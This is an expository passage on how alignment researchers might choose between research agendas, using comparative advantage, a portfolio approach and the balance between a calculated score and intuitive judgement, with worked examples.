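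Comparative advantage is a better way than chance to divide people among agendas. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with two people, Carlie and Dave, and two jobs that need one person each. Carlie would produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 and 4. If Carlie takes the outreach job and Dave the research job, they produce 8 units together, while the reverse produces 6. So Dave should do research, even though Carlie is better at it and he is better at outreach. Similarly, a researcher who would be slightly better in B than in A might still do more good in A if a mathematician who could contribute only to B wants the place in B.

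All this depends on whether other people respond. If Dave is going to do outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing by joining him but adds 2 units by doing research. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends starting with the option that looks best when everyone else's choice is fixed, then adjusting for comparative advantage as far as the evidence allows. This adjustment requires knowing how good other people would be at each option, which is hard to find out. Friends are a poor sample, because someone surrounded by gifted theorists may conclude that theory is not their comparative advantage even though few people elsewhere in the field can do it.

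A community that can coordinate would instead start by asking how many people each agenda should have, and then who should move. 80,000 Hours calls this the portfolio approach. Its rough ideal would put only about 40 per cent of people in the most effective area even if everyone agreed on the ranking, partly because returns diminish and partly because work elsewhere produces information. The percentages are guesses that could easily be off by 10 points or more. Nobody has the authority to assign alignment researchers to agendas, though funders come closest. A funder who wanted B to grow to 12 people could announce four places, and the other 16 researchers would know to look elsewhere.

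### How much to leave to judgement

Some people would do all of this arithmetic, putting numbers on everything relevant to the decision, and then throw the calculation away and choose by feel. *Do the math, then burn the math and go with your gut* attributes this procedure to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The economist Alfred Marshall described much the same procedure for economics in a letter of 1906. The arithmetic is meant to make people think through the details and notice where their views are inconsistent.

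A researcher who has spent a year near both agendas knows many things that the score's five inputs leave out, such as which group is about to break up. In the example, B's lead was so small that A had a 40 per cent chance of being better, so it would be silly to overrule a well-informed preference for A because of the score.

Gut feelings rest on assumptions too, and nobody can inspect them. A person who feels drawn to A may be responding to its prospects for reducing risk, or to its salaries and the number of friends who work there. Few people can feel the difference between crowding ratios of 5 and 15, though that difference decided the choice between A and B. Writing the number down at least lets other people challenge it.

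*Premature optimization* (2024), an essay that draws on experience in technology companies, describes a middle course in which one often moves back and forth between a formal model and one's intuition. A simple first model implies that one should do something radically different, and thinking that through reveals an important factor the model left out. One then revises the model and checks its implications again. According to the essay, many decisions can be quantified in principle, but doing so is hard enough that it is sensible to hold off until one has a good model.

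Suppose the researcher calculates that B is better but feels sure that it isn't. They then realise that they don't believe anyone would use B's results before the deadline. This is a reason to lower their estimate of B's importance, and halving it makes A the better choice. The revision is legitimate, but the researcher would probably not have looked for a missing factor if the first answer had been A. They can partly guard against this by looking for the strongest missing factor on each side before calculating either score, and by writing down beforehand how large a lead would change their mind. They can reasonably rely on their own judgement when the lead is 1.5, but when it is 20 they should be able to name the input that is wrong before going against the result.
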